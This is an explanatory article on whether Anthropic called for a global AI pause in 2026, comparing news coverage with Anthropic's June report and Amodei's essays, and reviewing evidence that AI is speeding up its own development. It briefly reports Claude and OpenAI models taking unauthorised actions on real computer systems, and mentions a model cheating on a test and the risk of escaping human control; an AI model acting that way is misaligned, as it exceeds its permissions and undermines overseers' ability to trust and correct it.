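# Did Anthropic propose a global pause in AI development? The Veja report and Anthropic's 2026 statements

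## The Veja report and the statements behind it

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude models. In 2026, the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published several statements on whether AI development should slow down. In June, news outlets in several languages presented the first as a proposal for a global pause, and in November the Brazilian news magazine Veja reportedly did the same.

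That description is too strong. In June Anthropic asked for agreements and checks that would let the leading developers pause together if they decided to, but it has not called for an immediate pause. In September and November Amodei argued for slower progress and against a halt, and in December he backed a pause on conditions that nobody has yet met.

Four texts carry these positions:

- On 4 June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, a research body inside the company, published Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause work on the most advanced AI.
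- In mid-September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay on his own website, proposed a three-step plan for slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting training.
- On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again on his own website, outlined legislation for AI companies and described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".
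- On 6 December Amodei wrote on X that he would support a worldwide pause if it were verifiable and included China, a position that Andrade (2026), in *CEO da Anthropic apoia pausa mundial da IA se a China participar*, reported for Veja the next day.

The list is not exhaustive. For instance, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also discusses the gap between the speed of AI and the speed of political institutions.

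The September essay gives only the month, but other publications show that it was out by Saturday 12 September. *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA* (Puel, 2026) published the full text in Spanish on 13 September, and the same journal's French version is dated 12 September. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), written on Thursday 17 September, places the essay "over the weekend".

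"Anthropic proposed" fits Favaro and Clark's report better than it fits the other three statements, because the report appeared on the company's site and used "we" for the company. Favaro heads the Anthropic Institute, and Clark is a co-founder of the company. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Warns AI May Soon Build Itself, Calls for Global Pause Mechanism* (2026) described the report as the first major publication of the institute, which had launched only in March. Amodei's essays are personal in form, but he also uses them to announce company commitments. In September, he wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to let outside evaluators work inside it.

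### Terms the statements rely on

*Frontier AI* means the most capable AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. The pause under discussion would temporarily stop companies from developing more capable models. Models already in use would stay available, and most ordinary software work would continue.

*Recursive self-improvement* is the process in which AI systems design and build their own successors. In June, Anthropic used the phrase for the end point, a system that can do this fully autonomously, and added that "We are not there yet". By September, Amodei was writing that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen" across the industry. He was using the phrase more loosely, for the stage at which AI does a growing share of the work of building the next AI while people still direct it, so the two statements don't conflict. "Full" recursive self-improvement refers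 to the later stage, when humans no longer drive the process. Several news reports also blurred the idea. Agence France-Presse (AFP), the French news agency, explained it as a system teaching itself to get smarter, which suggests one model improving itself as it runs. The concern in Anthropic's texts is mostly about a chain of models, each building the next.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described *alignment* as industry shorthand for making sure AI matches human values and intentions. A system is misaligned if, for example, it pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its user wanted. In all of Anthropic's arguments, the purpose of slowing down is to give alignment research time to catch up. If models build their successors, a fault in one generation could pass to the next and grow harder to find.

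The last distinction is between *unilateral* and *coordinated* action. A company acts unilaterally when it slows or stops regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic has done this on a small scale, without needing anyone else's agreement. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company temporarily halted some of its own training. Anthropic also suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models after three incidents it had disclosed in July.

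A coordinated pause needs several developers, in several countries, to stop on the same terms. It also needs *verification*, a way for each developer to check that the others have stopped. Anthropic argued in June that a single lab could pause immediately but would achieve much less, because its pause would mainly change which company was in front. Most of the disagreement over whether Anthropic "proposed a pause" arises because the company asked for the means to make a coordinated pause possible, and many headlines left out the coordination.

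### The missing article

As people have described it, the Veja item reported that a San Francisco firm had proposed a global pause in AI development because of signs that the newest models could escape human control. Searches turn up no Veja article from November 2026 with that content. The article may still exist, perhaps behind a paywall or under a headline that does not mention a pause.

The wording closely matches an AFP dispatch from June, sent out the day Anthropic published its report. The Portuguese version, Estado de Minas' *Anthropic sugere pausa global no desenvolvimento da IA* (2026), was published in Brazil late on 4 June. In its first sentence, Anthropic proposes a "pausa global" (global pause) in the face of "sinais de que os modelos mais recentes poderiam escapar do controle humano" (signs that the most recent models could escape human control). The second sentence places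 the company in San Francisco. Together, these two sentences contain all three elements of the supposed Veja report.

The dispatch circulated widely. A second Brazilian newspaper, Correio do Povo, ran a story under the identical headline, *Anthropic sugere pausa global no desenvolvimento da IA*. CR Hoy in Costa Rica carried the Spanish text the same afternoon as *Anthropic sugiere una pausa global en el desarrollo de la IA* (2026). Newspapers subscribe to agencies such as AFP to reprint this kind of copy, and a Brazilian magazine would have had easy access to it.

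The supposed Veja article therefore probably reused the AFP text, though the five-month gap between them makes this less likely. Veja may have repeated the June sentence as background in a later piece, or someone who passed the story on may have given it the wrong month. The available evidence does not show which is correct, or rule out a separate article that used similar words by coincidence.

Part of the phrase could instead have come from an article in Veja itself. On 29 September, Segalla (2026) wrote in *Estamos em perigo?* about the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock market listing. According to the line under the headline, the company admitted that advanced systems "podem escapar ao controle humano" (may escape human control). A reader could have merged that warning with later news about slowing down. But the headline and summary describe a risk disclosure to investors and don't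 mention a global pause, so the AFP dispatch remains the better fit.

The articles that Veja can be shown to have published follow Anthropic's statements fairly closely. On 13 September, Ferraz (2026) reported in *CEO da Anthropic pede que empresas desacelerem avanço da inteligência artificial* that Amodei was asking companies to slow the advance of AI because safety mechanisms might not keep up with new capabilities. "Desacelerar" (slow down) is the right verb for the September essay. On 30 November the magazine ran two pieces. *Treinamento de próxima IA avançada da Anthropic é adiado; saiba motivo* (VEJA, 2026) covered a delay in training the company's next advanced model, a decision by one company about one model. The other piece was a column by Gryzinski (2026), *Dario Amodei defende moderar IA, mas sua turma quer "dominar o mundo"*, whose headline described Amodei as in favour of "moderating"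 AI.

Veja first mentioned a worldwide pause in a headline on 7 December, when Andrade reported Amodei's post on X, and that headline included the condition about China. The article is too late to be the November report, and its headline makes a more qualified claim than the sentence people attribute to the magazine.

Veja's readers had also seen much about loss of control by then. On 9 September alone, *O medo que OpenAI e Anthropic discutem longe dos holofotes* (Machado da Costa, 2026) described executives who feared an out-of-control superintelligence, and *Pesquisador da Anthropic alerta para risco da IA ‘matar todos nós’* (Erlich, 2026) covered the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. After this coverage, a line about models escaping human control would not have stood out as old news.

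If Veja did report the claim in November as new, it was wrong about the claim's timing as well as its strength. In an essay that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, rejected a pause. He made one exception, writing that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

### How the June headlines differed

The strength of the AFP story's wording varied between languages. The English original, Pigman's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, used "calls for" in its headline and the milder "suggested" in its first sentence. The Portuguese and Spanish versions did the reverse, with "suggests" (*sugere*, *sugiere*) in the headline and "proposed" (*propôs*, *propuso*) in the first sentence. The supposed Veja wording, which also uses "proposed", follows the first sentence of the translation.

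The translations in Estado de Minas and CR Hoy also omitted the word "frontier" from Anthropic's phrase "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Pigman had quoted the full sentence. A Brazilian or Costa Rican reader could reasonably have taken the option to cover AI in general, although the preceding paragraph in both versions refers to cutting-edge AI.

The dispatch's opening sentence has a larger problem in every language, because it turned a warning about where AI development might lead into a description of existing models. Pigman wrote that the reason for the pause was that "the latest models are beginning to show signs they could escape human control". Favaro and Clark's report was mainly about AI speeding up its own development, and it treated loss of control as a risk that full recursive self-improvement might increase. It did mention rare misalignment in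 current models, but as something that could compound over later generations.

Other outlets went further than AFP. In the Dominican Republic, Ensegundos.do's *Anthropic exige una pausa global en la IA* (2026) used the strongest verb, "demands", and its summary called the proposed pause "global e inmediata" (global and immediate). "Immediate" is wrong, because the June report asked for systems that did not yet exist and that a credible pause would need first. In Brazil, Meio News' *Dona do Claude pede pausa na IA* used the softer "asks for" but still described a request to stop.

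The headline of *Fortune*'s *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) ended with the company urging "a global pause on development", but the article said that Anthropic advocated a pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. The article's account is much closer to the source but still goes slightly beyond it. Favaro and Clark had listed the agreement of other labs as something a meaningful pause would *require*, and said that they expected Anthropic would join one if others verifiably did.

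The more accurate reports mostly said that Anthropic had called for a way to pause AI development, not for a pause itself. The Deep Dive wrote that the company "calls for" a "pause mechanism", which is about right, though "calls for" a pause would be too strong. Gontijo (2026), in *Anthropic propõe “botão de pausa” para conter avanço descontrolado da inteligência artificial*, made the same distinction with the phrase "pause button", which refers to a means of pausing. Scientific American wrote that Anthropic had "floated" a global coordination mechanism. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) also included the conditions, reporting that the company had suggested the world might benefit from a slowdown, provided that its global peers agreed and someone could set up ways to enforce it.

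Clark's explanation that day supports the narrower reading. In an interview with the BBC's *Newsnight*, he compared the AI industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake pedal, and said that "you want the option" to slow down. Pigman quoted the interview in AFP's English dispatch, which ran under a headline that Anthropic was calling for a pause. The remark does not appear in the Portuguese text that Estado de Minas printed.

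## An option to pause: Anthropic's report of June 2026

Everything Anthropic wrote about a pause in June is in the last five paragraphs of a long report, *When AI builds itself*, by Favaro and Clark. Most of the report presents evidence that AI is speeding up the company's own research. It discusses policy only at the end, under the heading "What should we do?".

Favaro and Clark wrote that if it were possible to slow AI development effectively, and so gain time to deal with its consequences, that would "likely be a good thing". But they warned that a slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Their support therefore depended on who slowed down. AFP's *Anthropic calls for global 'pause' of AI development* (2026), in the version that the Irish site The Journal printed, kept the warning about rivals but left out the condition, so Anthropic appeared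 to approve of a worldwide slowdown without first considering whether one could work.

Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, so that "societal structures and alignment research" can keep up. It offered to help build the systems that a credible pause would need. It also expected that, once those systems existed, it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

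### Calling, asking and promising

A speech act is what a person does by saying something, such as ordering, asking or promising. Much of the June coverage conflated four different speech acts.

| Speech act | What the speaker does | Anthropic in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Calling for a pause now | Asks developers to stop building more capable models | No |
| Asking for the option | Asks for agreements and checks that would make a pause possible | Yes |
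| Promising to join under conditions | Commits to stopping if others stop | In part: it predicted that it would |
| Promising to stop alone | Commits to stopping whatever others do | No, and it argued against doing so |

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published an open letter that clearly called for a pause. It asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute had good reason to welcome a similar call from a leading developer, but in the headline of its *Statement* (2026) on the June report, it wrote only that Anthropic "considers a pause".

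Clark also suggested that any decision to pause would come later. He told CNN that "at some point in the future we might want that option", according to MacDailyNews' *Anthropic urges AI industry to develop ‘brake pedal’ as self-improving systems approach* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the company had stopped short of calling for an immediate unilateral pause. Anthropic did not call for an immediate coordinated pause either.

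Anthropic's conditional commitment is weaker than it first appears. The company wrote "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", which is a prediction about its own behaviour, so carrying on would not strictly break a promise. The prediction also depends on verification systems existing and on other frontier developers slowing down or stopping in a way that those systems can confirm, and Anthropic controls neither. Favaro and Clark did not say whether *every* frontier developer must take part. If so, a single company's refusal would release Anthropic as well.

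Even so, the sentence has some value, because it tells rivals and governments what to expect and a refusal would damage Anthropic's reputation. The firm commitments in the passage are instead to do research, take actions towards building the verification systems, organise conversations and publish the results.

Anthropic's wording was more urgent by 31 August, when its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asked the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing "as soon as possible". The June text had said only that an option would be good to have. The August text still requests the mechanism rather than a pause. The word "lawful" probably refers to competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Favaro and Clark had not raised that problem.

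### What a pause would require

Favaro and Clark set out what a meaningful slowdown or pause would take:

- Several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to take part.
- They would have to agree to stop under the same conditions.
- Each would have to be able to check that the others had really stopped, and that nobody was using the pause to get ahead in secret.
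- The agreement would have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

They offered no proposals on the last item, although the details would determine what kind of pause this was. The trigger could be a capability, such as a model that can train its successor without help, or an accident. The stated purpose does not settle when to lift the pause either. Alignment researchers might agree on a test for models to pass, but nobody has a test for whether "societal structures" have caught up. Without one, a temporary pause could last indefinitely or end as soon as a participant lost patience.

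Favaro and Clark explained why compliance with a pause would be hard to check. They thought that even detecting a breach would be much harder than with other technologies, because developers can hide a training run more easily than a government can hide a missile silo. Verifying that there is no breach is a higher standard still. They also noted that anyone who secretly continued while others paused could take the lead.

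Their list includes no penalty for cheating. The Internet Governance Project (2026) objected that even with reliable detection, governments that complied with a pause would have no way to enforce it on a large and powerful government that did not. It added that Anthropic had recognised the collective action problems but offered only a promise of research in response. Anthropic's conditional commitment does imply a mild penalty, because the company would be free to resume if a rival did. This would deter cheating only if the others found out before the cheat had gained a meaningful lead.

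In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Goldstein read the proposal as an arms control plan and pointed to a different gap. The word "China" never appears in the report, though a global pause would be out of reach without Beijing. Goldstein is right about the omission, which news reports obscured. In the version of the AFP dispatch under Pigman's name, Anthropic "said" a pause would need companies in the United States and China, but Favaro and Clark mentioned only "multiple countries". An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai was more careful and treated both countries' participation as implied by the conditions. That inference is sound because the leading developers outside the United States are mostly Chinese. In December, Amodei made the condition explicit.

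Goldstein was less accurate about chips. He listed control of chip supply among the challenges Anthropic had acknowledged, and quoted a sentence about progress depending entirely on "the availability of compute" (computing power). That sentence comes from the description of a future in which AI builds itself. Favaro and Clark did not propose controls on chips.

The June text also leaves it unclear who would be in charge. "Frontier AI developers" would use the verification systems on one another, while policymakers appear mainly as participants in the promised conversations. OpenAI had taken a different position the day before, arguing in a passage quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules, and that no single lab should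 decide the pace of AI. The two positions are compatible, because Anthropic had not specified who the adjudicator would be, and it could be a government. By the end of July, both companies had endorsed a staff letter asking the US government to help.

### The case against pausing alone

Favaro and Clark accepted that Anthropic could immediately pause on its own. They objected that a lone pause "accomplishes much less", because it would put another company in the lead without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

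Anthropic had made a similar argument earlier in 2026, when it loosened its own safety policy. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026). That claim is stronger than "accomplishes much less", which allows that a lone pause would accomplish something.

Part of the argument is that if one lab stops, the others will continue and one of them will take the lead. Whether that happens depends on the length of the pause and the size of the lab's lead. A lab that is six months ahead can stop for two months and still be ahead, but it will lose its lead if it stops indefinitely. Losing the lead then makes the world less safe only if the new leader is less careful. Anthropic assumes this about its rivals, but an outsider need not. And if alignment turns out to be extremely hard, it may matter little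 which company reaches the dangerous stage first.

The rest of the argument is about politics, and Favaro and Clark gave no evidence for it. A leading company that gave up revenue out of concern about its own models would be much harder to dismiss than one that published a warning and kept training. Governments might take that as a reason to act, and staff at other labs might press their managers to follow. A pause could also go badly. Customers would move to competitors, and officials might lose interest in a company that no longer led the field. The lab would also fall behind in studying how the most capable models misbehave, because it would no longer be building them. No frontier developer has tried a full, open-ended pause, so it is unclear whether the benefits would outweigh the harms.

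The closest thing to a trial of a pause came in the summer of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic halted some training of unreleased models for several weeks and OpenAI halted some of its own for two weeks, each after its models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems. Nolan thought the two companies now appeared to be competing to look the most attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. This is some evidence against the simple view that pausing only helps a company's rivals.

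It isn't strong evidence, because each company was reacting to its own failures, not to the other's pause. Anthropic paused only its higher-risk training environments, and Axios reported that most of the affected work had resumed by the time the company announced the pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

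In its August post, Anthropic similarly distinguished pacing within a company, where managers put safety before speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the field, which needs industry and government to coordinate. Anthropic has since gone further by itself, pausing the general release of new advanced models on 30 November, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). However, this pause applies to releases, and a company can continue to train models without releasing them.

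The June argument is therefore fairly convincing about a long pause by a lab whose rivals are close behind. It is weak about a pause of a few weeks or months, and Anthropic's conduct since June suggests the company sees some use in acting alone.

### Three possible futures

How much the world needs the option depends on where the technology is heading. Favaro and Clark described three futures, without dates or probabilities.

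Progress that now looks exponential could flatten, perhaps because more computing power and data do not produce a great researcher's judgment, or because chips and electricity run short. Today's models would still spread through the economy and change it, but governments would have the most time to adapt. Favaro and Clark included this scenario "for completeness" and thought it unlikely, since none of the capabilities they could measure had yet levelled off.

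They thought the most likely outcome was that the efficiency gains would keep compounding while people stayed in charge. AI would do most of the work of developing AI, but humans would still choose the research directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The same efficiency could also be used for mass surveillance or for manipulation tailored to each person. The steps that had not sped up would still limit the pace of the whole process, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic had already run into this limit because Claude was producing code faster than people could review it.

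The remaining possibility is full recursive self-improvement. The supply of computing power would set the speed of development, and people would mostly oversee and check the work. Favaro and Clark called this plausible, and were least certain about how alignment would turn out in this case. Models might find solutions that people had missed, or be wise enough to halt development if they found none. Misalignment might also grow from one generation of models to the next until people lost control.

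A way to pause would matter most in this last future, but it would have to exist before that future arrived, which makes timing a difficulty for the proposal. Favaro and Clark noted that earlier verification regimes took decades to build and added, "We don't have that long." A month earlier, in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark had put the chance that AI would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. This sounds more alarming than the June report, in which people are still in charge in the most likely future. The two are consistent if that future is a stage on the way to full self-improvement, but someone who read only the report would not learn how short Clark expected that stage to be.

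Later evidence counts against a stall. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR also observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as a notice at the start of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states. The findings also don't show whether people will stay in charge.

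### The claim about models escaping control

AFP's line that the latest models were showing signs of escaping human control has no counterpart in Favaro and Clark's report.

Two passages in Anthropic's text come close. In one, Favaro and Clark warned that people might be more likely to lose control of AI if it reached *full* recursive self-improvement. The other, about compounding faults, starts from "rare occurrences of misalignment present in today's models". That rare misalignment exists today, but the loss of control would come only at the end of a chain of future models, in one of several outcomes that Favaro and Clark considered possible.

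A hypothetical example shows how different the two claims are. Suppose a model acts against its developer's intentions in one task out of 10,000, and that rate doubles with each generation. After ten generations, it would be about one in ten. Someone could believe this and still think that today's model is under control. The report contains no such figures and no evidence that misalignment grows this way, so its warning rests on a plausible mechanism.

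Misalignment is also a much broader category than escape from human control, which happens when developers can no longer correct a model or switch it off. A model that cheats on a test to get a higher score is misaligned, but its developers can still control it.

AFP's reporter stated the claim as background, without attributing it to Anthropic. Other newsrooms then attributed it to the company. The photo caption in The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026) begins with "Anthropic says" and continues with AFP's words about signs of escape. ABC7's *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control* (2026), a CNN story on the website of a Los Angeles television station, had a summary that quoted Anthropic as saying the most powerful models "are showing they could escape human control". The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*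 (2026) got both points right on the same day. Its headline was about a plan, for use if society struggled to manage the technology.

AFP's sentence would have seemed better founded in November than it was in June. On 30 July, eight weeks after the dispatch, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A reader in November could easily have taken the sentence as a reference to these incidents, which were not yet public when AFP wrote it.

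### What came of the promised meetings

Favaro and Clark promised that "in the coming months" Anthropic would organise conversations with policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies about recursive self-improvement and better ways to coordinate. Scientific American said the purpose was to find out whether a coordinated slowdown could work in practice. The results were to be made public.

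Six months later, searches have found no published result. The conversations may have taken place in private, or the results may still be published. The Anthropic Institute's research agenda cannot be that result, because Anthropic (2026) last updated it on 7 May, four weeks before the promise. On the page introducing the institute, Anthropic had already asked who should be told if AI systems begin to improve themselves, and how the world should govern such systems.

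The idea of an option to pause also gained support elsewhere. In late July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI if necessary. Amodei, Clark and Kaplan signed it, and Nolan reported that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies within hours. According to Fortune (2026), the tools it requested would verify that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. These requirements are close to the conditions in Anthropic's June report and now had the support of OpenAI, its main rival, but the mechanism still did not exist.

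Clark was still describing the same obstacle in mid-September. In an interview with the American broadcaster NPR, he called slowing AI a "collective action problem", a standard term for a situation in which everyone would gain if all held back, but anyone who holds back alone loses out (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*).

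## Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development

Anthropic asked for the option of a pause because it expects AI to take over more and more of the work of building AI. The worry is much older than the company. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces it to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. The argument from there to a loss of control runs roughly like this:

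1. AI does a growing share of the work of AI research.
2. This makes AI capabilities improve faster.
3. Oversight, meaning the work of checking what models do and correcting them, does not speed up as much.
4. So people may lose control of models that have become too capable for them to check.

Nearly all the published measurements are of how much of the work AI does. Since November there has also been an outside estimate of how much faster progress has become at Anthropic. There is little evidence about oversight. A lag in oversight also wouldn't be enough to support the conclusion, because it does harm only if models that nobody can check properly also behave badly.

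### What Anthropic measured

Favaro and Clark reported in June that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's main codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. If anything, the figure is too low, because Anthropic cannot trace every line Claude wrote and some of the remaining code came from other automatic tools. But Claude's share of the code is a poor measure of how much faster development has become, since an engineer still has to tell Claude what to write and check the result.

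Output per engineer is a closer measure of how much AI speeds up development. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the quantity of code but not its quality. At the start of the same text they compared 2026 with 2021–2025 instead, a period that includes a year when output was already rising. Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic would probably never have assigned an engineer to this for four years, so the fixes did not speed up the next model's development by that much.

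In March Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, a model then available only inside the company, than they would have without AI. The question covered only projects they would have been working on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Favaro and Clark expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, since developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In May METR (2026) more bluntly criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey, which it thought provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size and its coarse questions and their framing. The March poll's larger sample partly addresses that criticism, but it does not correct a bias that the respondents share.

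Tests with a fixed score don't rely on self-reports. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. The models can be compared fairly because they all do the same task, but the size of the speed-up depends on how slow the starting code was. Favaro and Clark warned readers not to treat these results as speed-ups of real training, where experts have presumably already made most of the easy improvements.

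Anthropic also gave Claude agents a whole research project, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, or about $22 an hour. That is around ten times the hours two people work in a normal week. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This limitation matters because agents working to raise a fixed score can easily find a method that works for little beyond the test.

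To test judgment, which is harder to score, Favaro and Clark took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. They showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, decided whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

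The researcher had erred in all 129 cases, so these results don't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone. But with so few cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the rise could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

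### Why the whole speeds up less than its parts

Amdahl's law, under which the slow steps limit the whole process, also gives the size of the gain. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work 10 times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8, the other 20 stay as they were, and the project takes 28 days. The whole is therefore about 3.6 times faster. In general, if a share *p* of the job becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes

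1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Raising *s* soon stops helping. If AI did the same 80 days of work 52 times faster, the project would speed up by about 4.6 times, and even if that work took no time at all the limit would be 5. Extending AI's help to 95 of the 100 days, at the original 10 times, would give about 6.9. Small signs of progress in judgment may therefore matter more than spectacular results in code optimisation.

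Besides code review, Favaro and Clark described a second bottleneck at Anthropic: staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Experiments also take as long as the chips need to run them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) similarly cautioned in September that although the company's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, overall progress would probably lag behind those figures because of many other bottlenecks.

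### The objection that automated coding is not self-improvement

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, was unimpressed by the June figures, arguing in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that more AI-written code shows a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology wrote that the big companies were all jumping on a "hype train". Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw some marketing in the report but also "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

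Giansiracusa has a point. Programmers have been getting better tools for decades, and none has set off a runaway process. Self-improvement requires a loop in which a model speeds up the research that produces a better model, which then speeds up the research further. The amount of merged code cannot show that this loop exists, especially while people still choose which problems to work on.

Favaro and Clark anticipated this objection. They replied that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that most other progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which Claude does well. They argued that even if Claude never learns to choose good problems, each researcher can now steer far more work than before. This is a good reason to expect faster progress, but in making the argument they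 concede part of the objection. As long as people have to set the direction, the time they take limits the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes.

They also replied that research judgment, or "taste", might be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. Researchers have since tested this more directly.

### Newer tests of long tasks and judgment

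METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Length here means the time a human expert would need, and the model may finish much sooner. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates the expert's time for each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time.

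In June, Favaro and Clark cited horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later, and a doubling time of roughly four months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

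Long time horizons are hard to measure. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its set that took eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. It also found that the trend depended somewhat on the mix of tasks. The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

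One likely reason is that companies train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and so works best where a computer can check them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the acceleration it could measure was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speedup might not extend to work that is harder to verify.

The best evidence that judgment is improving comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests models on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model designs experiments and draws conclusions, while a fixed coding agent does the programming so that coding skill doesn't affect the comparison. The standard for each problem is the best attempt from a group of 24 human experts. A model that matches the expert's score with half as much computing power for experiments counts as having twice the taste.

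Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 on this scale, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the experts, but it is unclear by how much. Jaffe and Sherburn also estimated that the best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. They found no such break in the trend for final scores. The two results are compatible if the problems have diminishing returns, because a slightly better score can then correspond to a large saving in computing power.

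*TasteVal* weakens the claim that humans have a secure advantage in research judgment but does not refute it, because Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the research problems. Critics consider choosing the problem the most important part of that judgment.

Records of everyday work give a less impressive picture. On 18 November OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) described how the company's own researchers use agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated these rates of completion without human help:

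| Type of research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended on the type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

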